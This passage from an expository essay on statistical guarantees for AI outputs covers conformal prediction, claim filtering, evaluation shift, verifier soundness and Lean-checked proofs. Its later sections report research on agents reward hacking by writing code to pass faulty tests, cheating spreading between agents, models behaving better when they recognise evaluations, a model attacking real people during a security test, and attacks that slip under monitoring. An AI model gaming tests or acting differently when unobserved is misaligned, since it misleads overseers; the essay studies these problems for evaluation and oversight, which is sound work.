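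2. Take a candidate answer to the new question and add its score to the calibration scores, as if it were the true answer.
3. Choose the base value and the adjustments to minimise a total cost. With a 90% target, a score costs 0.9 for each unit by which it exceeds its threshold and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls below.
4. Keep the candidate if its score is no higher than the new question's threshold.

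The penalties used in the fit explain why this works. Raising the Portuguese adjustment slightly reduces the total penalty by 0.9 for every Portuguese score above its threshold and adds 0.1 for every one below. At the best fit these changes balance, so about one Portuguese score is above its threshold for every nine below. The same ratio holds for questions about drug interactions and for all questions together. The new question is exchangeable with the others, so its score has about a 10% chance of being above its threshold.

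A few scores can sit exactly on their thresholds, which makes the sets slightly too generous. With n calibration cases and a list of k groups, coverage in a group with share P(G) lies between 1 − α and

1 − α + k / ((n + 1) × P(G)).

A randomised version removes the excess. Without randomisation, for the 2,000 test questions and the three groups (everyone, Portuguese, drug interactions), the excess is at most 0.75 percentage points for drug interactions and 6 for Portuguese. If the developer adds the overlap between Portuguese and drug interactions as a fourth group, the limit for that group is 133 percentage points, so the formula no longer rules out a set that contains everything. Leaving the overlap out is also risky, because it makes up only 6% of the Portuguese questions. The sets could miss every question in it and still cover 90% of each larger group.

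Choosing the family therefore means choosing reference classes, but the developer does this openly and in advance. Anyone can read the list and object that it leaves out pregnant patients. Covering every listed class also removes some of the conflict between classes. The doctor had to choose between accuracies of 98% and 80%, but the prediction sets have at least 90% coverage in both classes because the method gives larger sets to the harder one. She doesn't have to decide which listed class is right, although she may still care about one that isn't listed.

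The list has to be fixed in advance because someone who looked at the failures could always find a group with poor coverage. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that developers often don't know which functions to include and that the stronger guarantee can make the prediction sets larger.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to groups that depend on the true answer as well as the input, such as patients who really have a collapsed lung. It also bounds the error in a group's coverage for a particular calibration sample, not just on average over samples. The bound is inversely proportional to the group's share and to the square root of the sample size, so a group a tenth as common needs a hundred times as much data for the same bound. The bound is very loose: for the 200 rare questions out of 2,000, one term alone is about 60 percentage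 points at 95% confidence, although the true coverage after separate calibration would typically vary by about two points.

### How rich the family can be

A patient might want coverage among "people like me" without anyone naming the groups beforehand. Barber and colleagues studied families containing many such groups. Their method finds a margin for every listed group that contains the patient and is large enough to matter, then uses the widest. This is safe, but it can make intervals wider than necessary, since one difficult group widens the interval for everyone in it.

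How much harder the guarantee is to achieve depends on the family's *VC dimension*, a measure of its complexity. This is the size of the largest set of cases for which, however some are selected, a group in the family contains the selected cases and none of the others. If each patient's record has d measurements and each group consists of everyone within some distance of some point, the VC dimension is d + 1.

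Barber and her colleagues prove that listing the groups is no better than protecting every subgroup above a certain size by raising the overall target, for example from 95% to 99.5%, if the dimension (under a slightly stricter definition) is at least 2n + 2. For a method that learns from 99 patients, this applies when each record has at least 199 measurements. The proof assumes that the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data, not just independent draws.

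Conversely, their method comes close to the best intervals of its type if the dimension is below a constant times δn/(log n)², where δ is the smallest share of the population that a protected group can have. With 10,000 calibration patients and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 12 times the constant. They don't specify the constant, so it is hard to say whether records with 20 measurements would qualify. The results do show that, with enough data, a modest family of groups can be protected without very wide intervals, whereas protecting every subgroup requires wide intervals however much data there is.

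### Limiting how far coverage strays

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, limit the variation in coverage instead of requiring the target in every group. Let m(x) be the chance that the prediction set misses the truth for input x. Marginal coverage limits the average of m(X), and conditional coverage limits its maximum. Between the two lies the requirement

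(E[m(X)^k])^(1/k) ≤ α,

which gets stricter as k rises because high powers give large miss rates more weight.

If each of the medical model's answers is treated as a prediction set with one member, the miss rate is 1% on common questions and 41% on rare ones. The average miss rate is 5%, but with k = 2 the result is √(0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41²), or 13%. A model that missed 5% of every kind of question would score 5% on both measures.

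Estimating the average of m(X)² requires pairs of cases, because m(x)² is the chance that two independent cases with input x both miss. Inputs rarely repeat exactly, so Lee and Ren use neighbourhoods of similar inputs, or weightings that decrease gradually away from a central point. They draw many such neighbourhoods or weightings at random, assign two calibration cases to each, and raise the threshold until the weighted share of pairs in which both cases miss is low enough.

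With a 90% target and k = 2, at least 75% of neighbourhoods have coverage above 80%. Marginal coverage alone would guarantee this for only half of them. At most 1% of neighbourhoods can have no coverage, compared with 10% under marginal coverage. But the user doesn't learn whether their own neighbourhood has low coverage.

The method also uses one threshold for all inputs. In a simulation, Lee and Ren made outcomes five times as variable for a fifth of the inputs. When the score ignored this difference, ordinary conformal prediction missed too often in that fifth, and their method improved coverage there by widening the intervals. The two methods gave similar results when the score already allowed for the difference, so a developer who can build such a score may gain little from the extra guarantee.

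### Removing doubtful claims from an answer

Lists of candidate answers suit diagnoses, but not a page of advice from a language model. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted conformal prediction to long answers by making the answer less specific. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true if he was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, or anywhere else in the state. A vaguer statement thus acts like a larger prediction set. Their method, *conformal factuality*, makes an answer vaguer by deleting claims:

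1. Collect prompts and the model's answers, and split each answer into separate claims.
2. Score every claim for confidence, for example by checking how often it recurs when the model answers again.
3. Have someone mark each claim true or false.
4. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. If the scores are 0.95, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and the claim at 0.7 is false, the threshold must be just above 0.7, so the true claim at 0.6 goes too.
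5. Rank these thresholds. With 99 answers and a 90% target, take the 90th smallest.
6. For a new prompt, delete every claim that scores below this threshold.

By the same argument about ranks, the new answer has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims, averaged over prompts (marginal coverage). Filtering raised the share of fully correct GPT-4 answers from 30% to 80% on FActScore (a test of biographies), from 78% to 93% on NaturalQuestions and from 75% to 95% on the mathematics test MATH. The filtered answers kept most of their claims.

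An empty answer counts as correct. Suppose the target is 80%, and of 1,000 filtered answers, 200 are empty and 200 contain a false claim. The method has met its target, but only 600 of the 800 non-empty answers, or 75%, are free of false claims. The 75% rate is the relevant one for a user reading an answer, because the user can see that it isn't empty.

The surviving claims can also mislead by omission, for instance if the filter deletes a true warning about kidney disease. The method also judges each claim separately, which *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes as independent scoring. In a chain of reasoning, the filter could therefore keep a conclusion after removing the steps that support it.

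### Thresholds that depend on the prompt

A single threshold is too lenient for some topics and too strict for others. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) applied the framework of weighted averages to claims, using features of the prompt and the answer. They also let the guaranteed error rate vary. In an experiment on the medical dataset MedLFQA, they chose an error rate for each answer that would keep about 70% of its claims, so one answer might carry a stronger guarantee than another. The method calibrates within bands of these error rates so that the guarantees hold in each band, not just on average across all answers.

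Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, do without named groups. They train a small network to predict a suitable threshold from a numerical summary of the prompt, divide the claim scores by this prediction, and then calibrate one threshold for the rescaled scores. They tested the method on 300 long answers in each of eight categories. The results for Gemma 3 12B, with an 80% target, were:

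| Category | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, adapted | Claims kept, one threshold | Claims kept, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 86% | 80% | 12% | 17% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 19% | 11% |
| Books | 86% | 81% | 16% | 20% |
| Cities | 86% | 81% | 13% | 16% |
| Movies | 88% | 80% | 15% | 19% |
| Landmarks | 80% | 79% | 19% | 21% |
| Events | 74% | 78% | 21% | 19% |

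The average distance from the target fell from 6.5 points to 0.9. Separate calibration for each category did slightly better, at 0.5, but it requires knowing the category of every prompt. The total amount of filtering hardly changed. Both methods deleted about four-fifths of the *true* claims, which is a lot to lose for an 80% guarantee.

These category results are averages over 100 random divisions of the data. Across divisions, the adapted method's coverage of a category typically varied by five or six points. The proof covers only the average over all prompts, so the better coverage by category is an experimental finding. GPT-4o labelled the claims, so strictly the guarantee is about claims that GPT-4o would accept, though its labels agreed fairly well with people's on a sample of 40.

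*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for each group, because its method, MACI, calibrates every group separately. MACI also uses a different filter. Three language models estimate the probability that each claim is true, and MACI keeps claims, from most to least probable, as long as the product of their probabilities stays above a threshold. For example, if the probabilities are 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6, the running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.55, so a threshold of 0.9 would keep the first three claims.

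Noh and his colleagues compared MACI with a single threshold and with the method of Cherian and colleagues, held to a fixed error rate. The shares of claims kept at an 80% target were:

| Dataset | One threshold | Prompt features | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA (medical questions) | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| WikiBio (biographies) | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| ExpertQA (questions from experts) | 13% | 18% | 45% |

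On the MedLFQA answers most likely to contain false claims, coverage was 73% with a single threshold, 78% with prompt features and 80% with MACI. MACI's coverage was also within one percentage point of the target whether the medical question was a request for information, interpretation or advice. On ExpertQA, its coverage ranged from 78% to 82% across subjects.

The table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using groups, because MACI also had better estimates of which claims were true. The researchers found that combining several models' estimates increased the share of claims MACI could keep. All these guarantees assume that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. When the researchers calibrated MACI on easier questions and tested it on harder ones, its coverage at the 80% target fell to between 65% and 77%, depending on the group.

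In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026), a language model answers a prompt several times, a second model scores each answer as a whole, and the user receives the answers that pass a threshold based on the prompt's estimated difficulty. This set is meant to contain at least one right answer. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, with a target of 95%, the share of sets containing a right answer rose from 80% to 88% in the worst of five difficulty groups, and the average set shrank from 4.7 answers to 2.4.

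The worst group still fell short of 95%, which the theorem allows because the family consisted of quadratic functions of difficulty and didn't include the five groups. On the trivia test TriviaQA, the basic version missed even its overall target, reaching 72.7% instead of 75%. This version cuts the set off after the best-scoring answer, which may remove a correct one. A stricter version that keeps the full set reached 75.3% overall and 74.6% in the worse of two groups, compared with 56.7% there for a single threshold.

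Under the average guarantee, someone with one filtered answer from an 80% procedure can say, "This answer came from a procedure that leaves no false claims in at least 80% of its answers, counting empty ones, to prompts like those used for calibration." If the guarantee is proven for a named group, they can change the ending to "to prompts of this named type." The method of Rubashevskii and his colleagues guarantees only the first statement, although the category results suggest that something close to the second is often true.

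## When the case in hand is not a random draw

A guarantee for "prompts like those used for calibration" helps a user only if their prompt resembles them. The Covid networks, for example, lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Less obvious differences also matter. Users choose which questions to ask, software may select which answer they see, and other AI systems may have joined the conversation before the model replies.

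### Harder questions

People mostly consult a model when they don't already know the answer, as Bob did with his algebra problem.

Suppose doctors face the same mix of questions as the invented medical model's test, 1,800 about common conditions and 200 about rare ones. They ask the model about all the rare conditions but answer eight out of nine common questions themselves. The model then receives 200 questions of each kind, and its accuracy is

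0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.79.

Accuracy falls from 95% to 79%, although the model answers each kind of question as well as it did in the test. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but p(x), the chance of a right answer to a given input, stays the same. It misleads only people who rely on the overall score. A doctor who knows that her question is about a rare condition should use the 59% accuracy for rare conditions, whatever other doctors ask.

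The doctors may also select questions within each kind. The 200 common questions they bring are probably the ones they found hardest. The model got 18 of the 1,800 common questions wrong, and if all 18 were among those 200, its accuracy on them would be 91% and its overall accuracy in use 75%. If the questions that doctors find hard are no harder than average for the model, its overall accuracy stays at 79%. The developer can't tell which is true without knowing how hard doctors found each test question.

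Selecting questions can also make a test harder than ordinary use. When Kelly and colleagues wrote Humanity's First Exam, they kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Exam scores therefore probably understate how often such models answer easy everyday questions correctly.

### The best-looking of several answers

Some systems generate several answers, score them with a judge (such as a set of software tests or a second model) and show the user only the highest-scoring one. An evaluation of single answers measures how often a randomly chosen answer is right, but the user of such a system sees an answer chosen for its score.

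A good judge makes the chosen answer more reliable. An imperfect one can make it less reliable, especially when it has many answers to choose from. Suppose 95% of a model's answers to some question are right, 4% contain mistakes that the judge always spots, and 1% contain mistakes that the judge scores above any right answer, such as a convincing reference to a trial that never took place. With n independent answers, the chosen one is right if none of them contains a convincing mistake and at least one is right. The probability of this is 0.99ⁿ − 0.04ⁿ:

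| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |

A second answer removes most of the mistakes the judge can spot. After that, extra answers mainly give the judge more chances to pick a wrong answer that looks right to it.

An experiment on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, shows how a judge can favour the wrong outputs. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which meant writing code to produce whatever the test expected. The instructions forbade this, but agents working alone still cheated 7% of the time.

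Vaid didn't study selection among several programs, but in that set-up any program that passed every test would be a cheat, so a system that generated many programs and kept one that passed would be keeping a cheat. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of being a cheat, 20 attempts would include at least one cheat about 77% of the time. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so selecting programs with a judge like that would have avoided most of the problem.

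### Slightly different questions

A user might trust an answer because the model got a nearly identical question right. Humanity's First Exam gives some reason for caution. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries, but averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to succeed across repeats and close variants.

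Weaker models had much larger gaps. The 12 models that Kelly and colleagues highlighted, out of 18 tested, all scored at least 98.5% when occasional success was enough, but the lowest score among them was 18.6% when they had to succeed every time. Someone who had seen the lowest-scoring model get a question right would have learned little about whether it would keep doing so.

A language model computes new token probabilities for every wording, so p(x) can differ between two questions that a person would consider equivalent. If the model samples its answers, the same wording can also produce different results. The combined scores don't show how much wording and sampling each contribute. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception, where most of the remaining errors were, than with text.

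The 96% to 98% is still a fair estimate for one question drawn at random from the exam and asked once. But a business that needs the model to handle every variant of a task should use the lower figure. Bigger changes in form can also lower the average, as removing the answer options from medical questions did.

### Wrong answers from other agents

A model can also do worse on the same question because of other text in its context. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They calibrated prediction sets to a 90% target using the answers the models gave when working alone. They then asked the questions again after an invented conversation in which other agents all supported the same wrong answer, with messages such as "Mary: I think this answer is (B)."

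Hu and Su illustrate the effect with made-up numbers. Suppose the prediction set contains every option the model assigns a probability of at least 0.42. On its own, the model assigns the right option a probability of 0.55, so the set contains it. After reading the other agents' messages, the model assigns 0.25 to the right option and 0.70 to the wrong one, so the set contains only the wrong answer.

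In the experiment, coverage fell from 90% to 73.9%, but it rose to about 94% when the other agents disagreed with one another or unanimously gave the right answer. The loss therefore came from unanimous wrong answers rather than from merely adding a conversation.

These figures use one threshold for all four models. With a separate threshold for each, coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B, 74% for Mistral-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B. Qwen and Gemma had assigned almost the same average probability to the right answers when working alone, so their confidence didn't show which was more vulnerable. Being larger didn't protect Qwen2.5-32B, whose coverage fell to 63%. All of these models are small by current standards, and the effect on the strongest models could be quite different.

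The drop in coverage also affects systems that use prediction sets to decide when to ask for help. Hu and Su tested a rule under which a system acts if the set contains one answer and otherwise consults a person. On questions where pressure had changed the system's top answer from right to wrong, a system that averaged the four smaller models' probabilities acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time, while Qwen2.5-32B did so 71% of the time.

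### Cheating that spreads between agents

Other agents can change how a model approaches a task as well as which answer it prefers. In Vaid's experiments, some agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Someone who had tested the agents only in isolation would have expected about 7%.

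The effect didn't always depend on seeing a cheat. Of 68 agents that worked alone but were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. Of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't told this, 4 cheated.

Rejecting the cheats reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. An AI reviewer rejected nearly all of them, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked better. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two.

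Cheating sometimes carried over to a new problem. When agents went on to a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was labelled "accepted", agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the others 2%. But on the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

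Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The 94% is also not an estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. But the experiments show that a model's success rate can depend heavily on what its teammates have done, which evaluators will miss if they test agents one at a time.

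### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators can add harder questions or other agents to a test, but they have a more difficult problem if a model recognises that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and behaves differently as a result.

Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in its November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, using tools that read the model's internal activity. In over two-fifths of the audit transcripts, the readings indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The share was higher than for three earlier Claude models, according to a blog post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already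 listed the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model behaves well 99% of the time when it treats a situation as a test and 90% of the time when it doesn't. If it treats 90% of test cases and 10% of real cases as tests, its rates of good behaviour are:

- 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 98.1% in the evaluation
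- 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 90.9% in real use.

Bad behaviour is almost five times as common in use as in the evaluation. A larger evaluation would only measure the 98.1% more precisely. If an evaluator knew that the model had treated 90% of the cases as tests, they could conclude that it behaved well in at least 81% of the remaining cases. At worst, all the bad behaviour, 1.9% of the total, fell within that remaining 10%, which would make 19% of those cases bad. If the model treated every case as a test, the score would set no limit on how often it behaves badly in cases it doesn't treat as tests.

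Evaluation awareness also makes improvements hard to interpret. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Newer models have behaved better, but Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

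A model can also be wrong about being in a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the July incident and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation isn't real. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence about real use, because the suspicion may be the reason for it.

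Close supervision during use could make up for some of this, but it may be getting harder too. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that its pre-release tests of models suggest that several properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

Evaluation awareness probably matters less for Bob's algebra problem than for an agent's conduct. A model that recognises an algebra test has no obvious reason to give a different answer, although it might put in more effort.

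### Reweighting the test

If a developer knows how real questions differ from test questions, they can correct the accuracy score without testing the model again. They give each kind of question a weight w, its share of real use divided by its share of the test, and calculate

corrected accuracy = Σ w(xᵢ)yᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ),

where yᵢ is 1 if the answer to question xᵢ is right and 0 if it is wrong. When half the real questions are about rare conditions, the weights in the medical example are 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for common questions and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for rare ones. The 1,782 right answers to common questions then count as 990 and the 118 right answers to rare ones as 590. The total is 1,580 out of 2,000, or 79%.

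The margin of error grows from about one percentage point to 3.4, because the result now depends heavily on only 200 rare questions. The correction assumes that the developer knows the mix in real use, that the test includes every kind of question users ask, and that the model does as well on each kind in use as in the test. The last assumption fails if doctors bring only the hardest of the common questions.

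In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and other statisticians used the same kind of weights to correct conformal prediction for covariate shift. Hu and Su explain that this doesn't help against pressure from other agents, because the questions are the same as before and so every weight is 1. A developer could treat the conversation as part of the input and weight that instead, but this would require the conversations to follow a stable pattern. An attacker who controls the other agents' messages can change them after the developer has made the correction.

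### Fresh samples and monitoring

A more direct remedy is to take a random sample of real requests and have experts mark the answers that users saw. This accounts for hard questions, selection among several answers and the usual influence of other agents, even if the developer doesn't know which of them is affecting the results. If 316 of 400 sampled answers are right, the estimate is 79%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Sampling real use also reduces the problem of evaluation awareness, because the model handles each request before anyone selects it for marking.

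The sample has to be random. Marking only the answers that users complained about, for example, would make the model look worse than it is. The experts also need to be able to recognise right answers, which isn't easy if users ask about things that experts find difficult. And future use has to resemble use during the period that the sample came from. Publishing the results could change how people use the model, since doctors who learn that it does badly on rare conditions may stop asking about them.

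The equivalent for prediction sets is to recalibrate them on cases from real use. When Hu and Su recalibrated the combined system on answers given under pressure, its coverage returned to 90%, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts only when the set contains a single answer would have acted on 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6% without pressure. The developer would also need examples of the pressure in advance, which an attacker has no reason to provide.

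Developers can also monitor a system for signs that its cases have changed. Comparing incoming questions with the test questions takes little work because nobody has to mark any answers, but it detects only changes that are visible in the questions. It would show that doctors were asking about rare diseases more often, but not the pressure in Hu and Su's experiment, where the questions stayed the same.

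Monitoring the share of right answers avoids this problem but requires marked answers, and an average can hide a serious failure. Hu and Su simulated an attacker who put pressure only on the 10% of questions about which the combined system was least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage only from 90.1% to 86.0%. With 100 marked answers the standard error is about three points, so a developer could easily mistake the overall drop for chance. Twenty marked answers from the low-confidence group would probably reveal the problem, but the developer would have to think to monitor that group separately.

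Some changes can be tested before release. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work. Hu and Su suggest a stress test that counts how often a model changes a right answer to match a unanimous wrong one. In two comparisons of six models each, the models that switched more often tended to have lower coverage under pressure, with rank correlations of −0.89 and −0.71 (−1 means exactly opposite rankings). The typical correlation was weaker, at −0.49, when the switching rate on one type of task was used to predict coverage on another, but it was no stronger when both figures came from the same questions. Hu and Su conclude that a developer doesn't need to run the stress test on the task the model will actually perform.

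## Checking the individual output

Reweighting, sampling and monitoring all give a user a better average, but a user can also check the individual answer. Suppose Bob's algebra problem asks for a positive number x for which x² − 40x = 84, and the model answers 42. Bob can substitute 42 into the equation and see that 1,764 − 1,680 = 84, so he knows the answer is right and no longer needs to rely on the model's 90% score on algebra benchmarks. Most answers are harder to check than this, and many checks are fallible, so the value of a check depends largely on how often it accepts wrong answers.

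### Answers that come with a proof

Amit and colleagues train models to supply the evidence themselves. Their work appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. A *self-proving model* gives an answer and then tries to convince a *verifier*, a fairly simple program that people have written and analysed by hand. In general the verifier can put several rounds of questions to the model, but their main example needs only one message. The task is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both:

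1. The model answers that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. As proof, it adds the numbers 1 and −1.
2. The verifier confirms that 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.
3. It confirms that 53 divides both 212 and 159.
4. It accepts the answer if both checks succeed, and otherwise rejects it.

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, 53, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. A wrong answer for the greatest common divisor always fails the check. For example, 51 fails because it doesn't divide 212. The number 1 divides both, but it fails because any sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so no proof could write 1 as such a sum.

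Three properties describe such a system:

- **Completeness:** for every question, some possible prover can get the verifier to accept the right answer with probability 1.
- **Soundness:** for every question, every wrong answer and every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, the *soundness error*.
- **Verifiability:** the probability that the verifier accepts this model's answer to a question drawn at random from the distribution μ.

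Completeness and soundness are properties of the verifier and hold for every input, whereas verifiability is a property of the model and is an average, like accuracy. Completeness therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular model can prove its right answers. But soundness holds even against a model that has unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code, and is optimized to make the verifier accept wrong answers. Harder questions or pressure from other agents can make a model's proofs fail more often, but they can't raise the soundness error.

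The researchers trained small language models, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. They tested each model on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Right answers | Proved answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

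The rewards worked slowly, in a single run that lasted more than a month. Runs that included the calculation steps took about 75 minutes each.

This verifier has a soundness error of zero, so every proved answer is right. A user with an accepted proof can ignore the 98.6%. A rejection is much harder to interpret. The model trained on answers and proofs failed to prove 39.7% of its answers, but only 1.2% of all its answers were wrong, so about 97% of the rejected answers were right. For the model that also learned the steps, the figure was about 65%.

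The method needs an exact definition of a right answer and a verifier for it. Computer scientists know how to build interactive proofs for a very wide range of mathematical problems, including some that no known program can solve quickly. But the Lisbon doctor's question about two drugs isn't a mathematical problem, and nobody can write a short program that recognises a safe combination.

### Soundness error and the chance of being wrong

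The soundness error limits how often the verifier accepts an answer *if the answer is wrong*. A user wants to know how likely the answer is to be wrong *if the verifier has accepted it*, which can be a very different probability.

Suppose a verifier has a soundness error of 1% and checks a model that is wrong 99.9% of the time. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are right and 99,900 are wrong. If the model proves all its right answers and the verifier also accepts 1% of the wrong ones, the most its soundness error allows, then 999 of the 1,099 accepted answers, or 91%, are wrong. The share would be higher if the model failed to prove some of its right answers.

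At most a share s of all outputs can be both wrong and accepted. If the verifier accepts a share β of the model's outputs, then

share of accepted answers that are wrong ≤ s / β.

Here β is about 1.1%, which gives 91% again. If the verifier accepted 96% of the outputs, the limit would be about 1%. A user who sees the verifier reject nearly everything should therefore be suspicious when it accepts something. The formula still depends on an average, because β varies with the model and the mix of questions.

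Repeated attempts cause the same problem as choosing the best-looking of several answers. Amit and colleagues suggest that a user whose answer fails the check could generate another, but each retry gives a wrong answer another chance to pass.

A much smaller soundness error removes these problems. If the verifier chooses its questions at random, it can repeat the whole check ten times with fresh questions and accept only if every run succeeds. A wrong answer then passes with probability at most 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. Even if the verifier accepts only one output in a thousand, no more than one accepted answer in 10¹⁷ is wrong. The model's accuracy then makes no practical difference, and a bug in the verifier is a greater concern. Repetition works because each run uses new randomness that the model can't predict, whereas a fixed test would give the same result every time.

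### Computer-checked mathematics

Mathematicians increasingly use this kind of check. In the programming language Lean, a proof is a piece of code, and a small core program called the *kernel* checks every step. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version of the proof followed the next day. OpenAI published both on 26 October and announced them in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

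A model's average performance has no bearing on whether a particular theorem is true. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. A source that succeeds on 9% of problems wouldn't deserve much trust on its word alone, but a proof that Lean has accepted doesn't depend on the source's word.

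Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. If someone translates "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" but leaves out the condition that the two numbers are prime, the statement becomes trivial, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Other mistakes are harder to see. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning.

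The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, and *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that a person needs to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but Anthropic's agents wrote some 13 million lines of code in 11 days to formalise its proof, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. The statement of the local smoothing conjecture takes more work to check because it relies on technical definitions, such as ways of measuring the size of a wave. A reader has less to check if those definitions come from a shared library that many mathematicians already use.

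Bad translations are common enough to matter. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026) describes an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including false statements, theorems with no content and unsound axioms. All had passed the machine check.

Searching for proofs can also make bad translations a larger share of the successes than of the original set. Suppose someone translates 1,000 hard problems without reading the results, and translation errors make 50 of them easy. An AI system then proves all 50 easy statements and 10% of the other 950. Lean accepts 145 proofs, and 50 of them, or 34%, are proofs of the wrong statement, although only 5% of the translations were bad. One precaution is to finalize the statement before anyone looks for a proof. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of the Lean community's discussions, users wanted "challenge files" that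 would do this for open problems, but warned that the statement in such a file could itself be wrong.

A reader also needs to know which claims Lean has checked. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 6 October results, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

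Sometimes a Lean proof covers only part of a paper. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers about four-dimensional spaces that are spheres in their overall shape but not in their smooth structure. The published build shows that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). One example is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many exist, which the accepted proof doesn't establish.

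*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) raises a different concern, that a Lean proof may not follow the written proof it accompanies. An AI system can change the argument until Lean accepts the code. The paper shows that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. It also proves that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve.

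This result matters more to someone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse a step of it than to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. If the formal statement matches the theorem, any accepted proof of it shows that the theorem is true, even a proof that has nothing in common with the written one.

### Certificates of stability

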